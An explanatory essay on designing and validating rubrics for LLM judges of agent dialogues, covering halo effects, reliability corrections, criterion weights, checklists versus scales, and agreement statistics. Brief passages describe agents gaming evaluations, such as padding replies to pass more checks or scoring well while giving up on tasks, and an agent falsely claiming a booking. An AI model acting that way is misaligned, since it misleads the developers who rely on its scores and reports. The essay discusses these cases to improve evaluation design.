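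The crowd workers also agreed with one another slightly better than the experts did at first. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49, against 0.41 for the experts, who reached 0.71 after a second round in which they corrected their scores. So good agreement doesn't rule out a halo effect, because if annotators share an overall impression and base all four scores on it, they will agree on all four criteria.

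Existing scores are enough to test for halo if several people scored each dialogue. Suppose Ana and Ben scored the same dialogues, and their scores correlate at 0.5 on planning and at 0.5 on prioritization. If planning and prioritization were the same quality, Ana's planning scores should also correlate at about 0.5 with Ben's prioritization scores, because it wouldn't matter which one Ben was scoring. If that correlation is only 0.2, the criteria are fairly distinct, and a correlation of 0.71 between them within each person's own scores would mostly be halo. Jiang and colleagues had the data for this test.

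The test misses any halo effect that Ana and Ben share, for example because the agent's friendly tone won both of them over. Editing the dialogues can catch this. If someone moves the agent's most important question from the start of a conversation to the end and changes nothing else, prioritization scores should fall and proactiveness scores should stay the same.

### Correcting a correlation for noise

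The halo effect makes criteria look more alike than they are, while random noise in the scores makes them look less alike. If a third of the variation in each criterion's scores is noise, even two criteria that measure the same quality will correlate at only about 0.67.

Charles Spearman published a correction for this in 1904:

r_true = r_observed / √(rel₁ × rel₂)

Here rel₁ and rel₂ are the reliabilities of the two sets of scores. Suppose two criteria correlate at 0.60 and each has a reliability of 0.667. Then √(0.667 × 0.667) is 0.667, and the corrected correlation is 0.60 / 0.667, or about 0.90, so the criteria are nearly the same even though their observed correlation is moderate.

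Since Jiang and colleagues give no reliabilities, nobody can apply the correction to their study properly. But it is easy to see how much depends on the missing numbers:

| Pair of criteria | Observed | If reliability is 0.9 | If reliability is 0.8 | If reliability is 0.667 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and prioritization (merged) | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 1.06 |
| Proactiveness and helpfulness (helpfulness dropped) | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
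| Proactiveness and clarification (both kept) | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Planning and clarification (both kept) | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.49 |

If the scores are very reliable, planning and prioritization are clearly different qualities, and the study lost information by merging them. If the reliability is 0.667, proactiveness and clarification are almost as redundant as planning and prioritization, and perhaps the study should have used two criteria instead of three.

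The 1.06 is impossible, because no correlation can exceed 1. Such a result can come from chance in a small sample, a reliability estimate that is too low, or related errors in the two sets of scores. The formula assumes that the errors are independent, but a halo effect makes them related, since an annotator in a generous mood scores both criteria too high. Correcting one person's scores for noise while ignoring halo therefore exaggerates the overlap. A safer method is to correct the correlation between Ana's planning scores and Ben's prioritization scores. In the example above, this gives 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4.

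The reliabilities also have to be for the same kind of scores as the correlation. Averages over three annotators are more reliable than one person's scores, so a developer who correlates averages needs the reliability of averages. It isn't clear whether Jiang and colleagues correlated averages or individual scores. One common way to estimate reliability is to split the ratings in half at random many times and see how well the halves agree. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) applies this method to people's ratings of how language models behave, then uses Spearman's formula to correct the correlations between those ratings and the models' descriptions of themselves.

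### Was it right to drop helpfulness?

In the travel-agent study, helpfulness correlated with every other criterion, and so did most of the others. Helpfulness had an average correlation of 0.59 with the rest, compared with 0.57 for prioritization, 0.55 for proactiveness, 0.53 for planning and 0.47 for clarification. Proactiveness and clarification both stayed in the rubric, although they correlated at 0.58, the same as prioritization and helpfulness.

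Averages can hide overlap that appears only when several criteria are combined. In a linear regression computed from the correlation table, the other four criteria together predict about 57% of the variation in helpfulness. The figure for prioritization is also about 57%, so this result alone doesn't show that helpfulness is more redundant than prioritization.

There are still good reasons to keep helpfulness out of the total score. It is a loosely defined overall impression, so it counts good planning and good questions a second time, and an agent trained on it could raise its score just by sounding pleasant.

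But dropping helpfulness would remove a useful check on the other criteria. Planning, proactiveness and clarification are only worth scoring if they make an agent better for the traveler, and people's overall opinion is one way to test that. In the same regression, planning and proactiveness each had a weight of 0.34, clarification 0.19 and prioritization 0.08. Once an annotator's planning score is known, the prioritization score adds almost nothing to a prediction of helpfulness, which is a better argument for merging the two than the 0.71. The remaining 43% of the variation is partly noise, but some of it may come from qualities that no other criterion covered, such as the accuracy of what the agent told the traveler.

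It is probably best to leave helpfulness out of the rubric's total and ask about it separately, for the whole conversation. Ideally, people who didn't score the other criteria would answer this question. When the same annotator gives all the scores, a halo effect will make the criteria seem to predict helpfulness even if they don't.

### Do LLM judges keep criteria apart?

LLM judges can fail to separate criteria, just as people do. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, using Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. A judge compares each model's answer with a baseline answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gives an overall verdict. The rank correlation between the judges' scores was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria, so the five criteria amounted to roughly one.

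Feuer and colleagues also tested whether the overall verdicts followed from the five scores. The scores explained 74% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, but at most 13% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without its reasoning step, so that judge's verdicts had little to do with how it filled in the rubric. Conciseness was the most distinct criterion, but partly because it didn't affect which answer the judges chose as better.

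These four judges were fairly weak by current standards, and they scored all the criteria in one call. Feuer and colleagues tried separate calls and found that the scores changed a lot but the ranking of models stayed the same. They conclude that scoring everything together did not cause the problem. That doesn't quite follow, because the ranking can stay the same even if the criteria become more distinct.

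Newer judges seem to do better. Haldar and colleagues had Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, two open models with about 27 billion parameters, score the SummEval summaries on each criterion in a separate call. They searched the models' internal activity for patterns that distinguished summaries the experts liked from those they didn't. Each criterion had its own set of patterns, so the models were not simply applying one general idea of quality to all four. In this respect they resembled the experts more than the crowd workers.

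Keeping criteria apart didn't ensure that the judges' scores matched the experts', however. On fluency, both judges agreed with the experts less than chance would predict (alphas of −0.42 and −0.11). One likely reason is that the rubric penalized formatting and capitalization errors, and every summary in the collection is in lowercase. The judges may have penalized the lowercase as the rubric required, while the experts ignored it.

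The travel-agent judge scored its three criteria in one call, and Jiang and colleagues describe the scores as generally not highly correlated. So scoring criteria in a single call doesn't always make their scores rise and fall together.

### An audit of judges as essay raters

The most careful measurement of halo in LLM judges is in Sunkavalli (2026), *LLM Judges as Raters*, which had 12 models score 2,377 student essays three times each. Sunkavalli wrote down the hypotheses and most of the analysis before collecting the data. The main set was 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national exam, which awards up to 200 points on each of five skills. The rest were in English. The exact figures may not carry over to agent dialogues, because the judges were scoring essays and had to give scores without explaining them first.

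To measure halo, Sunkavalli removed the part of each score that essay quality, judge severity and skill difficulty could predict, then calculated the correlation that remained between the five skills. On the Brazilian essays, this averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 depending on the judge. The planned comparison was with trained human raters, who averaged 0.15 on a different set of essays, so the judges appeared to show more halo than people.

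A second comparison, in which judges and people scored the same English essays on the same traits, reversed the result. The median judge had a halo of 0.19 on one set, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters, and 0.37 on another, against 0.53 and 0.59. The human raters' figures rose from between 0 and 0.26 in the first analysis to between 0.36 and 0.59 in the second only because the model now included the judges. Halo figures from different studies therefore can't be compared. Sunkavalli leaves open whether judges or people show more halo.

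In the audit, six of the cheaper judges rescored 125 essays with a separate call for each skill. Their median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. This experiment wasn't part of the original plan, but it supports the common advice to score one criterion per call.

The largest effect in the audit was the difference in judges' severity, meaning how harshly they score in general. On the 1,000-point Brazilian scale, Llama 3.3 70B scored 30 points above the human reference on average and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 points below it. That gap of 219 points is more than a full level on each of the five skills. A table of correlations can't show this difference, because subtracting the same number of points from every score leaves the correlations unchanged. All 12 judges had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56.

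Severity also changed between versions of the same judge. The average score fell by 133 points from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 and rose by 125 from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite. All five version changes in the audit had a detectable effect. If a developer's judge gets an update between testing the old agent and the new one, the difference in the agents' scores could easily come from the judge. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions was enough to detect four of the five changes reliably, but the smallest change needed about 100 essays.

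Two of the audit's predictions failed. Sunkavalli expected that correcting for severity would change which judges agreed best with people, but found no convincing evidence that it did. Sunkavalli also expected updates to change the judges' severity but not their agreement with people, yet agreement changed too in four of the five cases.

### How weights change the result

Once the criteria are settled, someone has to decide how much each one counts. Jiang and colleagues simply added their three scores. Gholami and colleagues chose unequal weights for the five criteria in *ToolTurns*, each of which the judge scored from 0 to 1:

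| Criterion | What it measures | Weight | Lowest to highest of nine agents | Weight × spread | Rank correlation with task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Does the final answer fit the tool results? | 0.30 | 0.708–0.866 | 0.047 | 0.60 |
| Consistency | Do the agent's claims match the tool results throughout? | 0.20 | 0.836–0.924 | 0.018 | −0.12 |
| Relevance | Do its turns address the request? | 0.20 | 0.581–0.788 | 0.041 | 0.28 |
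| Efficiency | Does it avoid unnecessary tool calls and turns? | 0.20 | 0.433–0.696 | 0.053 | 0.15 |
| Adaptability | Does it handle vague requests and corrections? | 0.10 | 0.569–0.908 | 0.034 | 0.58 |

The last two columns are calculated from the averages that Gholami and colleagues published for each agent. They show that the official weights are a poor guide to which criteria decide the ranking. Consistency and efficiency have the same weight, but the agents hardly differ on consistency, so it barely affects the ranking. Efficiency varies about three times as much and influences the total more than any other criterion, though only slightly more than correctness.

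Efficiency also decided first place. GPT-5.4-mini beat Claude Opus 4.8 by 0.817 to 0.809, and its advantage on efficiency contributed 0.018, more than its overall lead. If efficiency and adaptability had swapped weights, Opus would have come first. Gholami and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from gaps this small.

The most influential criteria were not the ones most closely related to task success. Adaptability tracked success about as well as correctness did, but had the lowest weight. Efficiency and consistency were almost unrelated to success. This helps explain why the rubric's ranking and the task-success ranking correlated at only 0.23. GLM-5.2, for instance, had the second-highest task success but came seventh on the rubric.

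With only nine agents, one unusual case can change these correlations substantially. Leaving out GPT-5.4-mini, which came first on the rubric and eighth on task success, raises the overall correlation to 0.64. The rubric seems to have worked tolerably well for most agents and badly for one that made few tool calls and often gave up, so these results don't show that dialogue quality and task success are generally unrelated. That agent's high score is still a serious weakness in the rubric, because training on it would push other agents toward the same behavior.

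Developers sometimes rescale the criteria so that agents' scores vary equally on each one. The weights then reflect how much each criterion influences the total. But rescaling would also magnify the tiny differences in consistency, many of which may be noise. Another option is to choose the weights that best predict task success, but doing this well requires far more than nine agents. When neither is practical, it is better to report the criteria separately than to combine them into a total that hides the choice of weights.

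### Four checks for a criterion

A criterion that belongs in the total should pass four checks.

| Check | How to test it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| It is distinct | Correlate it with each other criterion, using scores from different annotators, and correct for unreliability | A corrected correlation above about 0.85 |
| It is reliable | Measure agreement between annotators on this criterion alone | Agreement well below that of the other criteria |
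| It separates systems | Compare the gap between agents with the change when the judge scores them again or a different judge scores them | The gap is no bigger than the change |
| It is related to the outcome | Correlate it with task success, accuracy or people's overall opinion | No relation, or a negative one |

The 0.85 limit is a convention. Feuer and colleagues use it for a closely related measure, the average correlation between two criteria divided by the average correlation within them.

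It makes sense to check reliability first, because the test for distinctness depends on it. When annotators disagree about a criterion, the first thing to try is rewriting the descriptions of its score levels. Agreement has to be reported separately for each criterion. Gholami and colleagues report a single weighted kappa of 0.53 between people and the judge across their five criteria, which could hide one criterion that works well and another that hardly works at all.

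Merging two criteria is reasonable if they are not distinct, but people should then score some dialogues with the new wording, which the travel-agent study did not do.

Small differences in score between systems can be noise. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) estimates how large a difference between two systems must be to stand out from the noise in several benchmarks with LLM judges. These thresholds ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points on a 0-to-5 scale, while the median improvement that researchers had reported was 0.28 points. The thresholds depend on the benchmark and the judge, so they don't apply directly to the travel agent. But its gains of 0.25 on proactiveness and 0.23 on clarification are small enough that they should have been reported with a margin of error.

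A criterion that doesn't distinguish between today's agents, like autonomy in *AdaPlanBench*, can still be worth keeping outside the total score. For example, nearly every booking agent may ask before charging a traveler's card, but a developer would want to know at once if a new version stopped asking. A pass/fail check is enough for that.

The outcome check also needs some judgment. Asking permission before paying may never raise the success rate, and will sometimes lower it, because some travelers will say no. It still belongs in the rubric if travelers have a right to be asked. The case for including efficiency is weaker because, although fewer tool calls save money and time, a developer can count them without a judge.

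All four checks depend on which dialogues people score. If every dialogue comes from one capable model talking to one cooperative simulated traveler, most criteria will seem redundant, and few will seem to matter. The sample should include weak agents, vague travelers and agents that are good at one thing and bad at another, such as one that asks the right questions about a trip to Lisbon but fails to book the flight.

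## Should a rubric use rating scales or pass/fail checks?

The Lisbon agent earned a 5 for proactiveness with one question, about a wheelchair for the traveler's mother. A developer could instead score that turn with yes/no checks written for this conversation:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Asks whether the mother needs help at the airport | Pass |
| Asks whether the stop on the way will be hard on her | Fail |
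| Offers to seat the two travelers together | Fail |
| Leaves the decision to the traveler | Pass |

The agent passes two of the four checks, so the same turn gets full marks on the scale and half marks on the checklist. Both scores are correct. A 5 on the scale requires the agent to find one need that fits this traveler, and it did. The checklist also counts the needs the agent missed.

A developer who sees only the 5 can't tell what the agent did to earn it or how it could improve. The failed checks show that immediately. But if another agent asked whether the mother carries medicine that has to stay cold, it would earn a 5 on the scale and pass only the last check, because nothing on the list matches that question.

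### Turning checks into a score

Anyone using pass/fail checks also has to decide how to score an agent that passes only some of them, such as two out of four. *MyPCBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a personal computer, reports both a weighted share of checks passed and the share of tasks on which the agent passed every check. These two figures can differ widely. In *Audio MultiChallenge*, Gemini 3 Pro Preview passed 83% of the checks in an average conversation but passed all of them in only 55% of conversations.

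Requiring an agent to pass every check makes sense when one error ruins the result, such as booking a ticket for the wrong date. It suits proactiveness less well, because few agents would raise every need on the Lisbon list, and a traveler might find it tiring if one did.

### How many points should a scale have?

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six LLMs score the same 150 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. For each item, they averaged the students' scores and the models' scores separately, then calculated an intraclass correlation (ICC) between the two sets of averages. This version of the ICC measures how closely the scores themselves match, so models that ranked the items in the same order as the students but scored each one a point too high would still get a lower ICC.

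| Scale | All six benchmarks | Open-ended answers (MT-Bench) | Summaries (SummEval) | Sentence similarity (STS-B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.517 | 0.582 | 0.905 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.570 | 0.463 | 0.878 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.470 | 0.567 | 0.928 |

The 0–5 scale did best overall, but the scale mattered much less than the task. On MT-Bench, the closest of the six benchmarks to a conversation with an assistant, 0–10 did best, though each benchmark supplied only 25 items, so that reversal could be due to chance. Raters could also give fractions such as 3.5 on every scale, so the study tested the range of the numbers and doesn't show that a scale with six possible scores is better than one with eleven.

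Li and colleagues show that scores on different scales are not interchangeable, so a developer who moves from a 5-point to a 10-point scale can't simply double the old scores. They converted each model's scores to a common range and measured how well the model agreed with itself across the three scales. The average intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.95 for judgments of toxic language but 0.74 on MT-Bench, where the smallest model, Mistral 7B, had an ICC of only 0.48.

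Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested the number of points more directly. Item response theory comes from educational testing, and it estimates a hidden quality for each item from the scores the item receives. In their model, the probability that a judge gives item j a score of at least k is

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ_j − β_k)))

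Here θ_j is the hidden quality of item j, and β_k is the quality at which the judge has a 50% chance of giving a score of k or higher. A larger α means the judge separates items above and below β_k more sharply.

Each judge received four versions of its prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks, and one with a few words replaced by synonyms. The scores were used to calculate how much the judge's use of the scale changed between versions and how reliable its scores were.

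The dialogues came from TopicalChat, a collection of conversations about everyday topics. For naturalness, the seven judges had reliabilities of 0.57 to 0.87 on a 3-point scale, 0.91 to 0.95 on a 5-point scale and 0.81 to 0.95 on a 7-point scale. Reliability was clearly higher with five points than with three, but seven points brought no consistent further improvement. These figures don't involve human scores. They show that a judge separates replies more finely on a 5-point scale, which is almost bound to happen when more scores are available, but they don't show whether people would separate the replies the same way.

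Two of the TopicalChat criteria used a yes/no score from the start. One of them, understandability, had the lowest reliability, between 0.34 and 0.53. This is probably because most replies are understandable, so a yes does little to distinguish them. Turning a broad quality into a yes/no question doesn't make it a good check. The Lisbon checks are informative because each one tests for something specific that an agent could easily miss.

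### How much should the level descriptions say?

Choi and colleagues also tried longer, more detailed instructions, which usually made judges less sensitive to trivial changes in the prompt. For naturalness, GPT-4o's variation between prompt versions fell from 0.28 to 0.10 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 0.29 to 0.12, where 0.10 or less counts as consistent, but Llama 4 Scout's rose from 0.33 to 0.44. Choi and colleagues conclude that asking the judge to reason step by step improves consistency further, but doing so made three of the seven judges less consistent on all five criteria.

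The content of the descriptions probably matters more than their length. *LH-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long business tasks, began with eight LLM-written criteria that used generic levels from "Inadequate" to "Expert". Experts then wrote four criteria whose levels depend on events visible in the log, such as whether the agent created one file before another. Average agreement between pairs of LLM judges rose from a kappa of 0.46 to 0.60. Tying the levels to observable events may well explain the gain, but the number of criteria and who wrote them also changed. The figures also don't show whether the judges agree with human annotators.

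Some rubrics describe only the top and bottom levels, which saves work. Neither of these studies tested that shortcut, but feedback on *TraceDance* (2026), a system that builds benchmarks from records of deployed agents, hints that it causes trouble. Annotators who reviewed the system's generated rubrics rated them highly, and their main complaint was about unclear boundaries between neighboring levels. A rubric that describes only its ends has no boundaries in the middle. The short Lisbon rubric has a milder form of this problem because it doesn't describe a 4, so graders can't use it to decide whether the agent's clarification deserved a 3 or a 4.

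Even complete descriptions of each score level can leave out things that human raters take for granted. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, 36.3% of the scores that human raters gave to essays by English learners were 4s or 5s, compared with at most 4.2% for LLM judges that read a description of every level. The raters may have shared conventions about what a 4 looks like that the descriptions didn't mention. For example, the top grammar level was labeled "native-like", which a judge could take literally. Adding a sample essay for each level would test this explanation. For a booking agent, the equivalent is a short sample dialogue at each level, chosen by the people whose scores the judge should match.

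### One criterion at a time or the whole rubric?

In September 2026, the same study tested three LLM judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) on samples from seven public benchmarks, split into nine sets. Each judge scored every set twice, once with a separate call for each criterion and once with the whole rubric in a single call. This gave 27 comparisons of the two methods' accuracy, measured against human labels.

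| Result | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Accuracy equal to within 5 percentage points | 16 |
| Too uncertain to tell | 7 |
| Whole rubric significantly better | 2 |
| Separate calls significantly better | 2 |

The whole rubric did better in two comparisons, both on the learner essays, by 5.9 points for Luna and 6.1 for Gemini. Separate calls did better for Luna on long answers to questions (by 5.3 points) and for Gemini on chatbot replies (by 4.5). After the usual correction for 27 comparisons, only the essay gains remained significant. One of the nine sets consisted of whole dialogues, but it had only 25, too few to detect a modest difference.

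Individual verdicts changed more than overall accuracy did. Luna's verdicts differed between formats on 24.3% of the checks and ratings. Much of that difference is noise, because repeating the whole-rubric call changed 13.8% of its verdicts on a smaller sample.

This seems to contradict the common advice to use separate calls, but that advice is mainly about the halo effect rather than accuracy. Separate calls are useful when a developer wants to know whether two criteria overlap. Grading criteria separately took two to ten times as many calls, but the total cost for Luna and Gemini was only about 1.8 times as high, mostly because a judge writes an explanation for every criterion either way.

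### General or task-specific checks?

Some checks, such as "Does the agent ask clear questions?", apply to any dialogue, while others, such as "Does the agent ask how many people are coming?", apply only to some. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds to test phone agents on 130 tasks with missing details. When a user says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the agent can find the restaurant in the user's history, but it has to ask about the time and the number of people.

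All seven agents scored between 94% and 100% on the general checks, which covered whether the agent's questions were specific, whether the user could answer them, and whether they offered options where appropriate. The task-specific results were much worse and showed that the agents asked too few questions. Claude Opus 5, the best agent, asked for only 44% of the details it could not have known. It passed 92% of the checks on whether it carried out the requested actions, but it passed every check on only 48% of tasks.

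Ning and colleagues also counted unnecessary questions. When they told Claude Sonnet 5 to clarify everything before starting, it asked for 85% of the missing details, up from 26%. But the share of its requests that obtained new, necessary information fell from 60% to 43%. A checklist of only the necessary questions would have shown the improvement but not the decline.

The same approach works for proactiveness. *π-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, gives each task a set of things the user wants but hasn't said. An agent gets credit for each one it deals with, either by acting or by asking a targeted question. A separate checklist checks whether it completed the task, so an agent can't earn proactiveness points by waiting for the user to state everything.

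Task-specific checks take a lot of work. For *iPrefBench*, coding agents drafted 188 tasks, then eight people revised them and two more tried them out, leaving 130. Having a model write all the checks takes less work but is risky. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which replacing model-written rubrics with human-written ones improved judges' accuracy by an average of 27%. The model-written rubrics had concentrated on surface features such as format and length. In another experiment, carelessly generated rubrics reduced GPT-4o's accuracy to 42.9%, from 55.6% with no rubric.

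A developer with thousands of new conversations a week can't write checks for each one, so general criteria are the practical choice for monitoring them. Hand-written checks can cover a smaller set of test tasks that every new version of the agent has to attempt.

### Asking for evidence

If a judge has to quote the dialogue, a program can confirm that the quoted words occur in the conversation, and a person can quickly see whether they support the score. The judge in *iPrefBench* marks a check as passed only if the record contains clear evidence for it, so doubtful cases always fail.

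The judge has to cite the right kind of evidence. When checking whether the agent booked the flight, the judge could accurately quote the Lisbon agent's claim that it had booked both seats and still reach the wrong verdict. For actions, the rubric should require the judge to cite the result of the tool call. Omissions are harder because no single quotation can prove that an agent never asked about a budget, but the judge can at least list the questions the agent did ask.

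### Before or after seeing the output?

Harfi and colleagues set their rubrics before the assistant replied, but in *Audio MultiChallenge* the rubric writers first talked to GPT-4o Audio Preview or Gemini 2.5 Pro until it made a mistake, then wrote checks for the reply it should have given.

Checks written after a failure catch mistakes that models actually make. But they focus on the weaknesses of the two models that made those mistakes, so a model with different weaknesses may score too high. A reasonable compromise is to write the rubric after reading pilot dialogues from several agents, then use it to score only new dialogues.

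During training, a fixed set of checks no longer distinguishes a model's better answers from its worse ones once the model has learned to pass them all. Some of the methods that Chen and colleagues survey therefore rewrite the checks as training goes on. This keeps the reward useful, but it means that a score from the tenth round can't be compared with one from the first.

### Do judges agree with people more on checks?

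Judges have matched people more closely in the checklist studies than in those that used scales or several levels:

| Study | What the judge scored | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Ning and colleagues | Pass/fail checks on phone tasks | 95.7% of checks, kappa 0.89 |
| *Audio MultiChallenge* | 1,712 pass/fail checks on replies | Kappa 0.873 for the best of six judges |
| *TraceDance* | Pass/fail decisions from a rubric with several levels | 81.0% of decisions |
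| Harfi and colleagues | Pass, partial or fail on an unstated need | Weighted kappa 0.59 |
| Gholami and colleagues | Five general criteria, scored from 0 to 1 | Weighted kappa 0.53 |

Weighting usually raises kappa, so the difference is not just a matter of the statistic.

The tasks differ in more than format, so this comparison doesn't show that pass/fail checks are better. In *iPrefBench* the judge had the user's profile and the correct answers, and only had to decide whether, say, the reservation was for four people. Recognizing an unstated need is much harder, and the balanced sample that Harfi and colleagues used left fewer easy cases. As in *AdaPlanBench*, only one person graded each of the 100 recorded runs in *iPrefBench*, so agreement between human graders is unknown.

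*A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (Bonzi, Bourgeade et al., 2026) used both formats on the same conversations. These were practice consultations like the ones French medical students take as exams, some recorded with students and some generated by LLMs. A judge used checklists to record which facts the patient had mentioned and which exam criteria the doctor had covered, and rated naturalness, fluency and coherence from 1 to 5.

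When the researchers lowered the simulated doctor's performance setting from 100% to 50%, the exam checklist score fell from 87% to 46%, while fluency fell only from 4.35 to 4.22 and coherence from 4.28 to 4.26. The exam score should fall much more than the other two, because a doctor can skip half the questions and still speak well.

Six annotators without medical training also scored a small set of these dialogues. Their agreement on naturalness, fluency and coherence was reportedly close to zero, and they agreed more on the checklists. But the checklists covered facts anyone can look up, such as whether the doctor asked about allergies, while the ratings covered qualities that people judge differently, such as naturalness. A fairer test would score one quality in both formats on the same dialogues, as with the wheelchair question, and have several people use each format.

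### Objections to checklists

Chen and colleagues raise several problems that affect rubrics in general and checklists most of all.

A judge with a list tends to ignore whatever isn't on it. The survey also cites a proof that for any fixed, finite set of criteria, the scores fail to track some possible standard of quality at all. This is less of a worry than ordinary gaps, because the proof allows for any standard, while a booking agent has to meet a fairly narrow one. Writing different checks for different tasks also avoids the proof's assumption that the list is fixed. To find ordinary gaps, *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), which tests the values that agents act on, had experts review a sample of 60 rubrics for missing, irrelevant, unclear and redundant items. To cover gaps the experts can't foresee, a rubric can include one open check, such as "Raises another need that fits this traveler", and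 require the judge to support it with a quotation. The question about cold medicine would then get credit, and if the same kind of question keeps appearing, the developer can add it to the list.

Longer replies also have more chances to pass checks. In *Audio MultiChallenge*, the number of checks a model passed rose almost linearly with the length of its replies, even though some checks penalized unwanted content. The researchers read the Gemini models' replies and thought their high scores reflected better understanding, not padding. However, a model trained on these checks could learn to pad its replies. Counting unnecessary questions or suggestions, as *iPrefBench* does, reduces the benefit of padding.

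Another objection is that criteria interfere with one another, and that longer lists allow more interactions. If the score simply adds up the passes, the Lisbon agent gets credit for requesting a wheelchair on a flight it never booked. The remedy is to make some checks depend on others, so that the wheelchair request counts only if there is a reservation. The judge's opinion on one check can also affect its verdict on the next, and running each check in a separate call can reduce this.

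Checks are also poor at telling good work from excellent work, because both may pass every check. The survey cites a study of legal tasks in which rubric scores had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with the true order of quality, compared with 0.91 for pairwise comparison. Legal tasks may be an extreme case, but when two booking agents pass nearly every check, comparing their dialogues directly will probably distinguish them better than a longer checklist would.

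LLM judges are sensitive to a rubric's wording. In one experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, small edits that seemed to preserve a rubric's criteria reduced a judge's accuracy in one subject area by up to 27.9%, while its results on standard benchmarks hardly changed. Rating scales have this problem too. Detailed instructions help somewhat, and a developer can measure the remaining sensitivity by paraphrasing the rubric and scoring the same dialogues again. Since good benchmark results won't reveal the problem, even an edit that seems harmless calls for a new comparison with human scores on the agent's own dialogues.

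## How is agreement between annotators measured?

If two careful people using the same rubric often score the same dialogue differently, no LLM judge can match both of them. Researchers therefore have several people independently score a shared set of dialogues, and calculate how well they agree before using their scores to check a judge.

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items to which both annotators give the same score. Suppose Ana and Ben each pass or fail 100 dialogues for proactiveness, first on a set where most agents do well and then on an even mix:

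| | Mostly good dialogues | Even mix |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 85 | 45 |
| Both fail | 5 | 45 |
| Only Ana passes | 5 | 5 |
| Only Ben passes | 5 | 5 |
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

In the first set, each annotator passes 90 dialogues. If they had assigned those passes at random, they would both have passed 81% of the dialogues (0.9 × 0.9) and both failed 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so they would have agreed on 82%. The same calculation gives 50% for the even mix.

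Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (A_o − A_e) / (1 − A_e)

Here A_o is the observed agreement and A_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the first set, Ana and Ben's agreement exceeds chance by 0.08 out of a possible 0.18, so kappa is 0.44. In the second, it exceeds chance by 0.40 out of a possible 0.50, so kappa is 0.80.

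### Why kappa falls when nearly everything passes

Kappa drops by almost half even though Ana and Ben disagree on ten dialogues in each set. Artstein and Poesio (2008) defend this drop in their survey of agreement measures, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*. They argue that reliable annotators must be able to tell the categories apart, and that when one category is rare, the test is whether they agree on it. In the first set, where failures are rare, Ana failed ten dialogues, and Ben failed only five of those ten.

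Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, considers it a flaw. In Gwet's example, two raters agree on 94.4% of 125 people, yet Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is −0.03. Gwet argues that raters guess only when they are unsure, so the correction should cover only the guesses. AC1, the coefficient Gwet proposed instead, estimates the share of guesses as 4p(1 − p), where p is the average share of passes. A guess between two options matches half the time, so the expected agreement is

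A_e = 2p(1 − p)

For the mostly good dialogues, p is 0.9 and A_e is 0.18, which makes AC1 (0.90 − 0.18) / 0.82, or 0.88.

This estimate assumes that lopsided scores come from confident annotators, but they can also come from lazy ones. Two people who never open the dialogues and each mark a random 95% of them "pass" will agree on about 90%, with a kappa around 0 and an AC1 around 0.90.

Kappa has the opposite problem, because it can be low even when the annotators are good. Suppose each annotator reaches the right verdict on 95% of dialogues, whether the dialogue deserves a pass or a fail, and their mistakes are independent. Gwet's formulas then give:

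| Dialogues that deserve a pass | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.905 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.905 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| 98% | 0.905 | 0.25 | 0.89 |

The annotators are equally accurate in every row, so kappa is a poor measure of their skill. The kappa of 0.25 is still useful because it reflects how unreliable their fails are when 98% of dialogues deserve a pass. Only about 28% of those fails are correct, since there are so many good dialogues that even a low error rate on them produces more fails than there are bad dialogues. A developer may prefer AC1 for checking whether annotators are competent, but should pay attention to kappa when using their fails to check a judge.

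It helps to publish the four counts, or at least the agreement on passes and fails separately. In the first set, the other annotator matched 94% of the passes that Ana and Ben gave, but only 50% of the fails. When the scores are less lopsided, the choice of coefficient hardly matters. The handbook chapter *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings* gives a fairly balanced table with 75% raw agreement, for which kappa, pi and AC1 are all between 0.49 and 0.51.

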